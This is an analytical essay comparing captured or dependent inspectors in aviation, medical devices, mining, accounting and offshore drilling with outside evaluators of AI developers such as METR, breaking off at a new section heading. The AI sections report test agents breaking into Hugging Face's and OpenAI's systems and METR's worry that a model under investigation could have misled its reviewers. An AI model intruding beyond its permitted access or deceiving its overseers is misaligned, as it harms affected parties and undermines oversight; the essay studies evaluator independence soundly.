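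The 737 MAX went through this system and entered service in 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which kept pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. Four of the representatives knew of the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2016 another representative asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, and how a faulty sensor would affect it. Boeing decided that the design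 violated no requirement, and the FAA never heard about the question.

The committee accepted that not every instance of this silence violated FAA regulations or guidance, so a representative could do the job as Boeing and the FAA had defined it and still leave the regulator unaware of a fatal flaw. Representatives also faced pressure. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two senior managers of the MAX programme told the committee that they knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem.

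The FAA was poorly equipped to discover what it wasn't told. About 45 FAA staff, only six of them senior engineers, oversaw the 1,500 representatives. The agency originally delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, and by late 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91. The committee attributed the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture, citing cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing. Democratic staff wrote the report, but an international panel of aviation regulators had already reached similar conclusions about delegation and staffing. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification complied with the regulations.

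No court has ruled on the representatives' conduct. In 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government by misleading the FAA about MCAS. That charge treats the FAA as a victim of Boeing rather than an agency serving the company's interests. In 2022 a jury acquitted the only individual charged, a former chief technical pilot. Boeing agreed to plead guilty in 2024, but a judge rejected the plea deal. Prosecutors then dropped the charge in return for a $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million for the victims' families and $455 million of spending on compliance and safety, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). The judge, Reed O'Connor, said he had no authority to block the deal, although it "fails to secure the necessary accountability". An appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026. It refused a rehearing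 in May, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). Boeing's lawyer had told the court that the company "has taken extraordinary steps to improve its internal processes", according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026).

Pressure on the certifiers continued after the crashes. The FAA alleged that managers outside the certification unit had interfered with its members between September 2018 and May 2019, a period that includes both crashes. It later found that a Boeing employee had pressed a certifier to sign off a non-compliant 737 MAX so the company could meet its delivery schedule. The FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million for this and other safety violations, a small sum for a company of Boeing's size.

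After the crashes, the FAA took back the power to issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025 it began to share the work, with Boeing and FAA staff issuing certificates for some planes in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) returned the whole task to Boeing in July 2026 because inspectors had seen comparable production quality whoever issued the certificates. The alternating weeks resembled the rotation of state and federal bank examiners, which exposed a gap in their ratings, but they were a weaker test because everyone at Boeing knew which weeks were the company's and that its authority depended on the result. They also tested only the checking of finished planes, while MCAS got through during design approval.

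### Implants that the certifier never opened

Makers of medical devices in Europe choose and pay a private company, known as a notified body, to check that their products meet safety rules. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, chose the German company TÜV Rheinland. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland had visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and had never tested an implant or looked at PIP's business records. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the visits.

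In its defence, TÜV Rheinland argued that its task was to inspect the manufacturing process and not the implants, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015), which reported that a French appeal court had cleared the company. After losing a round in France's highest court, TÜV Rheinland also told reporters that PIP's fraud was "undetectable" (Medical Xpress, 2018).

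The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence rejected the second argument in 2021. It held that the company should have noticed that PIP had bought far too little gel from its only authorised supplier for the number of implants it made, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). For example, 100,000 implants of 300 grams each would need 30 tonnes of gel. If the invoices added up to only 5 tonnes, an auditor could see the shortfall without laboratory tests. The court awarded €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women, roughly €39 million in total. Three months later, an appeal court in Paris found negligence and ordered compensation for some 2,700 women, though it dismissed many other claims (DW's *TÜV guilty of 'negligence' over breast implants* (2021)).

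Courts elsewhere disagreed. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read a maker's business records, although it must act if it has evidence that a device may not comply. DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017) described the ruling as, in practice, allowing notified bodies to rely on the manufacturer's data. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) reports that German courts had dismissed the last of more than 240 claims by November 2023. Courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain had also rejected claims. In the French criminal case against PIP's executives, the judges recognised TÜV Rheinland as a victim of the fraud.

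None of these rulings rests on evidence that PIP put pressure on TÜV Rheinland or that TÜV's auditors suspected anything, so the case doesn't meet the test for capture. It does show how little an honest certifier may find if the client knows when it will visit and the law doesn't require it to examine the product. A certifier competing on price also has little reason to do checks that neither the client nor the law requires. The EU has since required notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years.

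### A stability declaration four months before a collapse

Brazilian mining companies must file a declaration of stability twice a year for each dam that holds mining waste, and must stop using any dam without one. The mining company hires a specialist auditor to sign the declaration. In September 2018 the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, another German certifier, signed one for a dam that the mining company Vale owned near Brumadinho. The dam collapsed on 25 January 2019, and the mud killed 272 people, counting two unborn children.

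State prosecutors obtained a chain of TÜV SÜD emails from May 2018. Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026) reports that the prosecutors believe the subsidiary's staff and a manager in Germany knew the dam was unstable and gave in to pressure from Vale. TNOnline's *Tribunal de Munique realiza audiências em processo contra TÜV SÜD* reports that the claimants in a German lawsuit say staff warned of losing contracts with Vale if they refused to certify. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a campaign group, alleges that the engineers switched to a faulty calculation method instead of refusing. The prosecutors also say that other certifiers had already pointed to risks in the dam, and if Vale turned to TÜV SÜD because of those warnings, it was looking for a more lenient auditor.

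If the allegations are true, Brumadinho is the clearest known case of a certifier weighing future contracts against a small chance of disaster, the choice in the shading inequality. TÜV SÜD denies them. It says that the dam was stable when its subsidiary signed, that the declarations followed Brazilian rules, that the German parent took no part in them, and that nobody has conclusively shown a causal link to the collapse. It also cites a November 2018 inspection by the Brazilian authorities that raised no safety concerns, but this is weaker evidence because the officials relied on the declaration instead of calculating the dam's stability themselves. A panel of engineers commissioned by Vale's lawyers partly supports the defence, since it found that the dam had shown no obvious signs of distress before it failed. But the panel also concluded that the dam had been only marginally stable, which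 a stability calculation should reveal.

Nearly eight years later, no court has decided whether the declaration was false. In Munich, 1,456 relatives and survivors, along with two municipalities, are seeking more than €600 million. The court scheduled hearings with three TÜV SÜD engineers for December 2026 and does not expect to rule before 2027. It must apply Brazilian law, according to a statement by the claimants' lawyers, Pogust Goodhead's *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026). In Brazil, 11 former Vale staff and four from TÜV SÜD face homicide charges, with hearings due to last until May 2027, as O Povo's *Brumadinho* (2026) reports. The only penalty imposed fairly quickly was a court order barring TÜV SÜD from issuing new reports in Brazil.

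### Andersen's two kinds of income from Enron

The energy company Enron hid debts in partnerships that its executives ran, and went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from the audit and about $27 million from other work for Enron. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says that Andersen ignored Enron's misconduct rather than upset a valuable client.

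The documents support much of that account, though they don't establish Andersen's motive. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client despite the risks in its accounting, and decided to keep it. A partner's summary of the meeting noted that fees could reach $100 million a year. Weeks later, after Enron complained about an in-house Andersen expert who had objected to its accounting, Andersen took him off Enron matters. In 2002 a committee of Enron's board concluded that Andersen had not fulfilled its professional responsibilities, and found that it had billed Enron $5.7 million for advice on partnerships whose accounting it then had to audit. Andersen's chief executive told Congress that Enron had withheld information about one of the partnerships. That may well be true, but it doesn't excuse Andersen's work on the others.

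The large accounting firms used to review one another's quality controls, and Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review around the time of Enron's bankruptcy. A few months later, Congress replaced these peer reviews with public inspection for auditors of listed companies.

In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed Enron documents. The case did not examine the audit itself. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction, ruling that the jury instructions were flawed. By then the firm had lost its clients and nearly all of its 85,000 staff. A few partners had decided to please the client, but the loss of reputation that DeAngelo's argument relies on mostly hurt people who had never worked on Enron.

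### Offshore inspectors on the public payroll

Oil companies did not choose or pay the inspectors of the US Minerals Management Service. The Interior Department's inspector general investigated the service's Lake Charles office in Louisiana after an anonymous letter alleged that inspectors let companies fill in their own inspection forms in pencil and then traced over the writing in ink. Investigators reviewed hundreds of files and found a small number with both pencil and ink, but couldn't tell whether anyone had altered them fraudulently.

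Inspectors had accepted hunting and fishing trips, and tickets to a college football game, from companies working offshore. One inspector carried out four inspections of a company's platforms while negotiating a job there. Most of the gifts predated 2007, when the agency dismissed a regional supervisor for accepting gifts, so ordinary discipline seems to have had some effect.

The inspector general published these findings in May 2010, five weeks after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, but a different district office oversaw that well. The report didn't identify a fault that a Lake Charles inspector had deliberately ignored, so it gives much stronger evidence that inspectors were influenced than that the influence caused harm. The government then split the service into separate bodies for leasing, safety enforcement and revenue, which addressed its conflicting mandates as well as the gifts.

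### Boiler inspectors who paid for explosions

In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several. Regular inspections were uncommon at the time, and a technician could have spotted the fault. More than 20 business owners responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers, which Koivula and Tlaie describe as the origin of the first TÜV. Prussia soon exempted the association's members from state inspection. In the United States, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began selling owners a policy that included regular inspection in 1866, and it spent much of the premium on inspectors.

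The boiler's owner chose and paid the inspector, just as Vale did, but an insurer that passed a bad boiler had to pay when it exploded. In a hypothetical case, a policy costs 500 a year and pays out 100,000 after an explosion, and an inspector finds a crack with a 2% chance of causing one within the year. Insuring the unrepaired boiler would bring in 500 against 2,000 in expected claims, so the insurer insists on a repair even if it loses the customer. A certifier that only collects a fee doesn't bear that expected loss. An association of owners had a weaker form of the insurer's incentive, because its members shared the costs of one another's accidents.

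Boilers also suited this arrangement because they exploded often enough for insurers to learn which faults mattered, and each loss was small beside an insurer's capital and easy to trace to one boiler. An insurer cares about harm only up to what the policy covers, so its incentive to inspect carefully would be much weaker for a dam above a town. It is hard to tell from the historical record how much the inspections helped, because careful owners were probably quicker to join an association or buy a policy, and boilers were improving anyway. The best sign that the arrangement worked is that governments with their own inspectors came to rely on it, and many American states still accept inspections by insurers.

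TÜV Rheinland and TÜV SÜD both grew out of the German boiler associations. Neither insured the women with PIP implants or the people living below Vale's dam. They continued the associations' inspection work, but they faced consequences for missed faults only through the courts.

### Investigators with nothing to certify

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents. Congress created it in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation and made it fully independent in 1975, reasoning that no agency could properly investigate accidents while part of a department whose own conduct might be in question. It can enter an accident site, seize wreckage and demand documents and testimony. Congress funds it, and it must send its budget request to Congress and the president at the same time, so the White House can't quietly cut the request first.

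The NTSB has repeatedly blamed the FAA as well as the companies. After a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in Florida in 1996, killing 110 people, the board listed among the causes the FAA's failure to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold. The board had recommended such measures after a similar fire in 1988. In 2025, it cited the FAA's ineffective oversight of Boeing as a contributing factor in the in-flight blowout of a panel on an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX.

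The NTSB has only about 400 staff and routinely invites the manufacturer and the airline to supply engineers for an investigation, because they know the aircraft best. It limits their influence by excluding them from the final analysis and controlling what they may disclose. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information from the Alaska Airlines investigation after a company executive discussed the case with journalists. The firm's engineers depend on the board for access, whereas outside auditors usually depend on the firm.

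The board can't order anyone to act, and the eight years between the cargo fire recommendation and the ValuJet crash show the harm that can result. It is also less protected from political pressure than it looks. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, before Brown's term had ended. That kind of power over appointments can make officials cautious.

### What differed

The table applies the five questions from the opening section to each case.

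| Inspector | Who chose? | Who paid? | What could it see? | Who could publish? | Who checked it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's certifiers | Boeing | Boeing | Most of the design work | Boeing and the FAA; concerns went through Boeing managers | About 45 FAA staff |
| TÜV Rheinland | PIP | PIP | What PIP showed on announced visits | Certificate public, audit findings private | Nobody tested the gel until 2010 |
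| TÜV SÜD | Vale | Vale | The dam and Vale's data | Declaration filed with the state, doubts private | Brief state inspections |
| Arthur Andersen | Enron | Enron | The accounts, except what managers withheld | Opinion public, doubts private | A rival accounting firm |
| Minerals Management Service | The state | The state | The whole platform | The agency | Inspector general, after a complaint |
| Boiler insurers | Boiler owner | Boiler owner | The boiler itself | The insurer, by refusing cover | Its own claims bill |
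| NTSB | Congress | Congress | Wreckage, records and witnesses | The board | Anyone, using the evidence it publishes |

Who chose and paid the inspectors doesn't separate the failures from the successes. Boiler insurers worked for the firms they inspected and still held up, because a missed fault soon cost them money. The offshore inspectors failed even though they worked for the public. Where inspectors would not lose money by missing a fault, it mattered more whether their doubts could reach someone outside the firm. Boeing's engineers, TÜV SÜD's staff and Andersen's expert all raised doubts in writing, but each time the doubts stayed inside the company that had something to lose.

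The NTSB can publish its doubts, but it has an easier job than a certifier. No manufacturer needs its approval to go on selling planes, so nobody is trying to buy its approval, and it investigates after the harm is visible. Giving a certifier legal powers and its own budget would end its dependence on clients, but it would still face pressure from companies that lose money each day they wait for a certificate.

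### Failures that nobody investigates

Inquiries can show how capture works, but not how common it is. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, and from 2010 to 2018 US airlines had a single passenger death. Delegation looks safe if judged by that record alone and reckless if judged by the MAX alone. Neither shows how many of Boeing's 1,500 representatives kept a similar concern to themselves on a plane that never crashed.

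Hindsight also makes ordinary documents look damning. Engineers at many firms write worried emails about structures that stand for decades, and prosecutors never read those emails. We would need to know how often engineers write such emails about structures that don't fail to judge how much weight to give one.

In March 2019, two months after the Brumadinho dam collapsed, dozens of other mining dams in Brazil had no valid stability declaration by the next deadline. The dams had hardly changed since the previous round, so either auditors had been too lenient before the collapse or they had become too cautious after it. The missing declarations alone aren't enough to tell which.

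## What outside evaluators of AI developers have been allowed to see and say

Frontier AI developers could release a model without any outsider's approval, whereas Vale needed someone's signature to keep using its dam and Boeing needed certificates to sell its planes. Outside evaluators could therefore examine the developers in 2025 and 2026 only by invitation, on terms they had to negotiate with each company.

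Most of the record concerns Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has for years tested models for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes early arrangements in which companies gave METR some non-public access and free computing without formally committing to continue. According to METR's *Updates*, by October 2026 it had reviewed several of Anthropic's safety reports, and its staff had spent three weeks at a time looking for weaknesses in the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own AI agents.

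In nearly all these cases, the company chose the evaluator, and nobody appears to have repeated the evaluator's work. The cases differ in who paid, what the evaluators could see, and who decided what they could publish.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let outsiders study the incident. Two METR staff and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, arrived that evening for a planned two-day visit. OpenAI invited them back for two more two-day visits in August, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

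The agreement set seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request, and covered events from 26 June to 13 July. It left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate, and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The team could therefore describe the events of those weeks in detail, but had no mandate to judge whether they were likely to happen again.

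The researchers couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked for data and OpenAI decided what to hand over. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts of individual agents' work, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts picked by a simpler and broader search, bringing the total to about 1,300. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the report would have been based on roughly a fifth of the transcripts the team eventually read.

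To test whether the larger set was complete, the team took 100 random messages that the agents had exchanged and looked for the transcript behind each one. It concluded that the agents in its set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Any evaluator who receives two overlapping records could use this method to check a company's disclosure. It would not detect an omission that affected both records, which is possible here because OpenAI supplied both.

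METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. Three people couldn't read transcripts of that length in six days, so they relied on one of the OpenAI models under investigation to do most of the reading. METR listed this as a limitation and said it couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. They had no access to the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had locked its own researchers out of that model too.

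OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, although METR had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of the work. METR's private report to OpenAI had contained more than a hundred verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public report to thirty, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response.

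METR wrote in a footnote that it had been aware throughout that its report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this awareness had affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. It still stood by its substantive claims.

Critics who discussed the report online thought the team was too small and the questions too narrow. Some argued that no other industry would call an investigation independent if its subject could edit the text and decide whether to invite the investigators again. METR states at the start of the report that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except what the text notes.

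METR saw what OpenAI removed, so it is well placed to vouch for that, and I see no reason in the report to doubt its account.

That assurance covers only deleted text. It doesn't address changes of emphasis or the complaint about scope, since a company doesn't need to redact the answer to a question it never agreed to. The best evidence in OpenAI's favour is that it brought the team back. It could also have refused to provide the fuller set of transcripts, which according to Reuters arrived only after the researchers had pointed out gaps.

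### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic writes reports on the dangers of its models and METR critiques some of them, so METR doesn't choose the subject. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without its redactions, and METR (2026) again had an unredacted report in March. A reviewer who sees both versions can tell readers whether the redacted parts matter, which outsiders without that access can't do.

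In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report arguing that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its Claude Opus 4.6 model automating research and development (R&D). METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all the work. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only the report. It agreed because other evidence, including its own tests, had since shown that the model couldn't do R&D in key fields.

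Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR published a second review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that anticipated the changes. The new review recommended that readers use the original review, which kept the criticism of the original text in view. It also said that Anthropic's argument relied heavily on non-public evidence, and that METR had not assessed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

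The May review is good evidence that METR will publish criticism of a company it depends on for access. But the criticism did Anthropic little harm, because METR endorsed the conclusion and the model was already on sale. Nobody has yet seen what would happen if an evaluator rejected the safety case for a model a company was about to release.

The next disagreement was over how to describe the size of the speedup from AI. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private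 report that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two, but it was still misleading. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Readers of the public version could not have discovered this. Of these engagements, this one comes closest to a backcheck, because an outsider compared what the company had written privately with what it had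 published.

### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR published a larger study of Anthropic on the same day, 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the terms. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

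Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 alongside its Haiku 5.5 model, while METR calculated 1.9 from the company's benchmark index. METR attributed the difference to including models that Anthropic hadn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). An evaluator limited to public models would have missed the most recent part of the trend.

The public can't check the result of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to say that evidence had been removed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It conceded that readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

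Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster, increasing the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right trade-off and said the company was still weighing it.

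The safety argument for the redactions is serious, since a detailed account of how to accelerate AI research would help anyone who wanted to do so. But the same details are trade secrets, so the redactions would look identical if Anthropic cared only about its competitors. The company also made the decision alone, when a neutral third party with access to the full text could have judged each deletion.

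Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the study came out, and investors may well welcome news that a company's products are improving twice as fast as before. Anthropic's willingness to let METR publish that estimate is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a finding that hurt its business. METR's remark about the August report was more awkward for the company, and Anthropic allowed that too.

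METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but the company dropped this part of the study midway, before METR had any conclusions that could be redacted. Readers know this only because METR reported it. There may be an innocent explanation.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, had already explained why secrecy is especially harmful here. Cotra argued that the science of losing control of AI is too young for anyone to "audit" companies in the usual sense, because it has no settled methods or standardised claims to verify. An accountant's opinion is useful even to readers who can't see the evidence, because they know the rules behind it. AI researchers still have to develop such rules by arguing over the evidence, which they can't do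 if only one evaluator has seen it.

### Who decides what evaluators publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence". Both companies also pledged in a White House accord signed that month to use independent evaluators.

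In private negotiations, however, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters, though Anthropic's position had apparently softened by 8 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees observe the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

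Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to comment on and approve reports by newer ones. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. The sources were anonymous, but Anthropic's reply confirms part of their account.

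Companies have some reason to worry about leaks, because an evaluator that holds several rivals' secrets is an attractive target. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public AI models, although it believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in which evaluators set out their minimum conditions. They asked for control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that they also argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

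On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had started work with employee-like access. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it wants to narrow the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. The six have desks, company hardware and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but not customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

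- Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public.
- The third tier has similar publication rights and adds employee-like access. METR is the only evaluator in it.

These terms are better for METR than those of the November study, which McCandlish described as a separate project. In that study, Anthropic could redact anything non-public. According to Clubic, it can now redact only within narrow categories agreed in advance. METR's embedded staff also do not share their work with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

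The tiers give every evaluator below METR a new incentive to please Anthropic. Anthropic reasonably starts new evaluators with limited rights so that it can see whether they are competent and keep secrets, but it also decides who moves up. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Anthropic could weaken the incentive to please it by promising in advance to promote any evaluator that meets a written security standard, whatever its report concludes.

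Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*) that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He also pointed out that Anthropic's comparison with resident bank examiners weakens its case, since banks get large teams whose members rotate.

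### Paid work and short visits

Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, was to be Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. Its work covers simulated attacks, tests of safeguards and assessments of whether models behave as intended. Anthropic lists financial independence among the things evaluators need, but it pays Accenture directly for the first phase. It says the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay, and it has discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money.

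Besides the fee, Accenture and Anthropic are connected by a joint business group, which they have run since December 2025 to promote Anthropic's products to other firms. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* found that their press releases about the evaluation didn't address the possible conflict. Andersen risked losing Enron, a client that also bought its advice, whereas Accenture helps sell the product that Faculty is testing. A damning report could therefore cost Accenture money even if Anthropic accepted it without complaint. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

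Unpaid evaluators face other limits, commonly a shortage of time, which can keep them from finding problems. SecureBio agreed to five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before release and reduced the scope of its work to fit, but then got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

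| Engagement | Payment | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August 2026 | No fee; about $400,000 of computing | Data supplied on request and interviews, but not the main model | OpenAI could redact anything non-public |
| METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | No fee | The model before release | Anthropic could review and edit the summary; METR approved the final text |
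| METR's study of Anthropic, August to October 2026 | No fee; free use of models | Internal data and interviews | Anthropic could redact anything non-public |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | No fee; desks and hardware | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic pays Accenture | More limited than METR's | More limited than METR's |

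### What employees risk by talking to evaluators

Suppose a developer fires a safety researcher over messages sent to an outside evaluator. The company says the researcher broke its confidentiality rules, and the researcher says briefing the evaluator was part of the job.

Both accounts could be partly true, because someone whose job is to brief an evaluator can still break a confidentiality rule while doing it. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the policy to judge.

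Such a dismissal would matter for evaluation regardless of who was right, because evaluators learn a great deal from employees. The team at OpenAI spoke in some depth with nine researchers, which helped it understand how OpenAI had assembled the data. If employees believe they could be fired for a frank answer, they will say less, and an evaluator can't flag what they leave out the way it can flag a redaction. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Privacy would help, but employees would also need to know in advance what they may discuss.

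### Access as payment

METR takes no fee that it could lose, so it seems to avoid the main problem with client-paid audits. But NPR quotes a METR disclosure that its work with unreleased models, along with its free use of companies' products, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

The fullest account is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came from a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and non-public information. The companies had no right to approve the report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements, but any of them could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and mentioned them only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes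 left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR explained that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this influenced the pilot's design and smaller decisions along the way.

The free computing METR receives is probably less important than its access to internal transcripts and unreleased models. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could presumably have paid for $400,000 of computing at OpenAI, but it can't buy the transcripts or models from anyone else. They make its reports worth reading and presumably help it attract staff and donors. A company can withdraw this access without penalty and without giving a reason.

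DeAngelo expected an audit firm's other clients to keep it honest, but this works less well when an evaluator receives access instead of fees. METR deals with a handful of developers, and each can see how it treats the others. If it is blunt about one, several may become more reluctant to invite it, so its other relationships can push it towards leniency. METR's footnote about the OpenAI investigation describes this worry, since it refers to AI developers in general.

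This can affect a report even if nobody involved is selfish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator expects to carry out ten more investigations, and that one blunt paragraph would reduce that number by 2%, or a fifth of an investigation. An evaluator who cares only about public safety could reasonably cut the paragraph if it would teach readers less than a fifth of an investigation would. The same choice then comes up for the next paragraph, and after twenty cuts the report may be much milder than the evidence warrants, though each cut was defensible. The calculation also overvalues the ten future investigations, because the evaluator will edit those reports in the same way.

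METR has some bargaining power with AI companies, although Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Anthropic gave METR employee-like access five months after METR wrote that an Anthropic report didn't support its own conclusion, so criticism doesn't automatically end the relationship. Companies that have publicly promised independent evaluation would also look bad if they dropped the best-known evaluator after a harsh report, though a less well-known evaluator has much less protection.

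METR has been open about these pressures, and few auditors in other industries have been as frank. This helps readers, but they can't tell from it how much to adjust. In the coin-jar experiments on conflicts of interest, people who knew about an adviser's bias still didn't discount the advice enough.

### Shared backgrounds and funders

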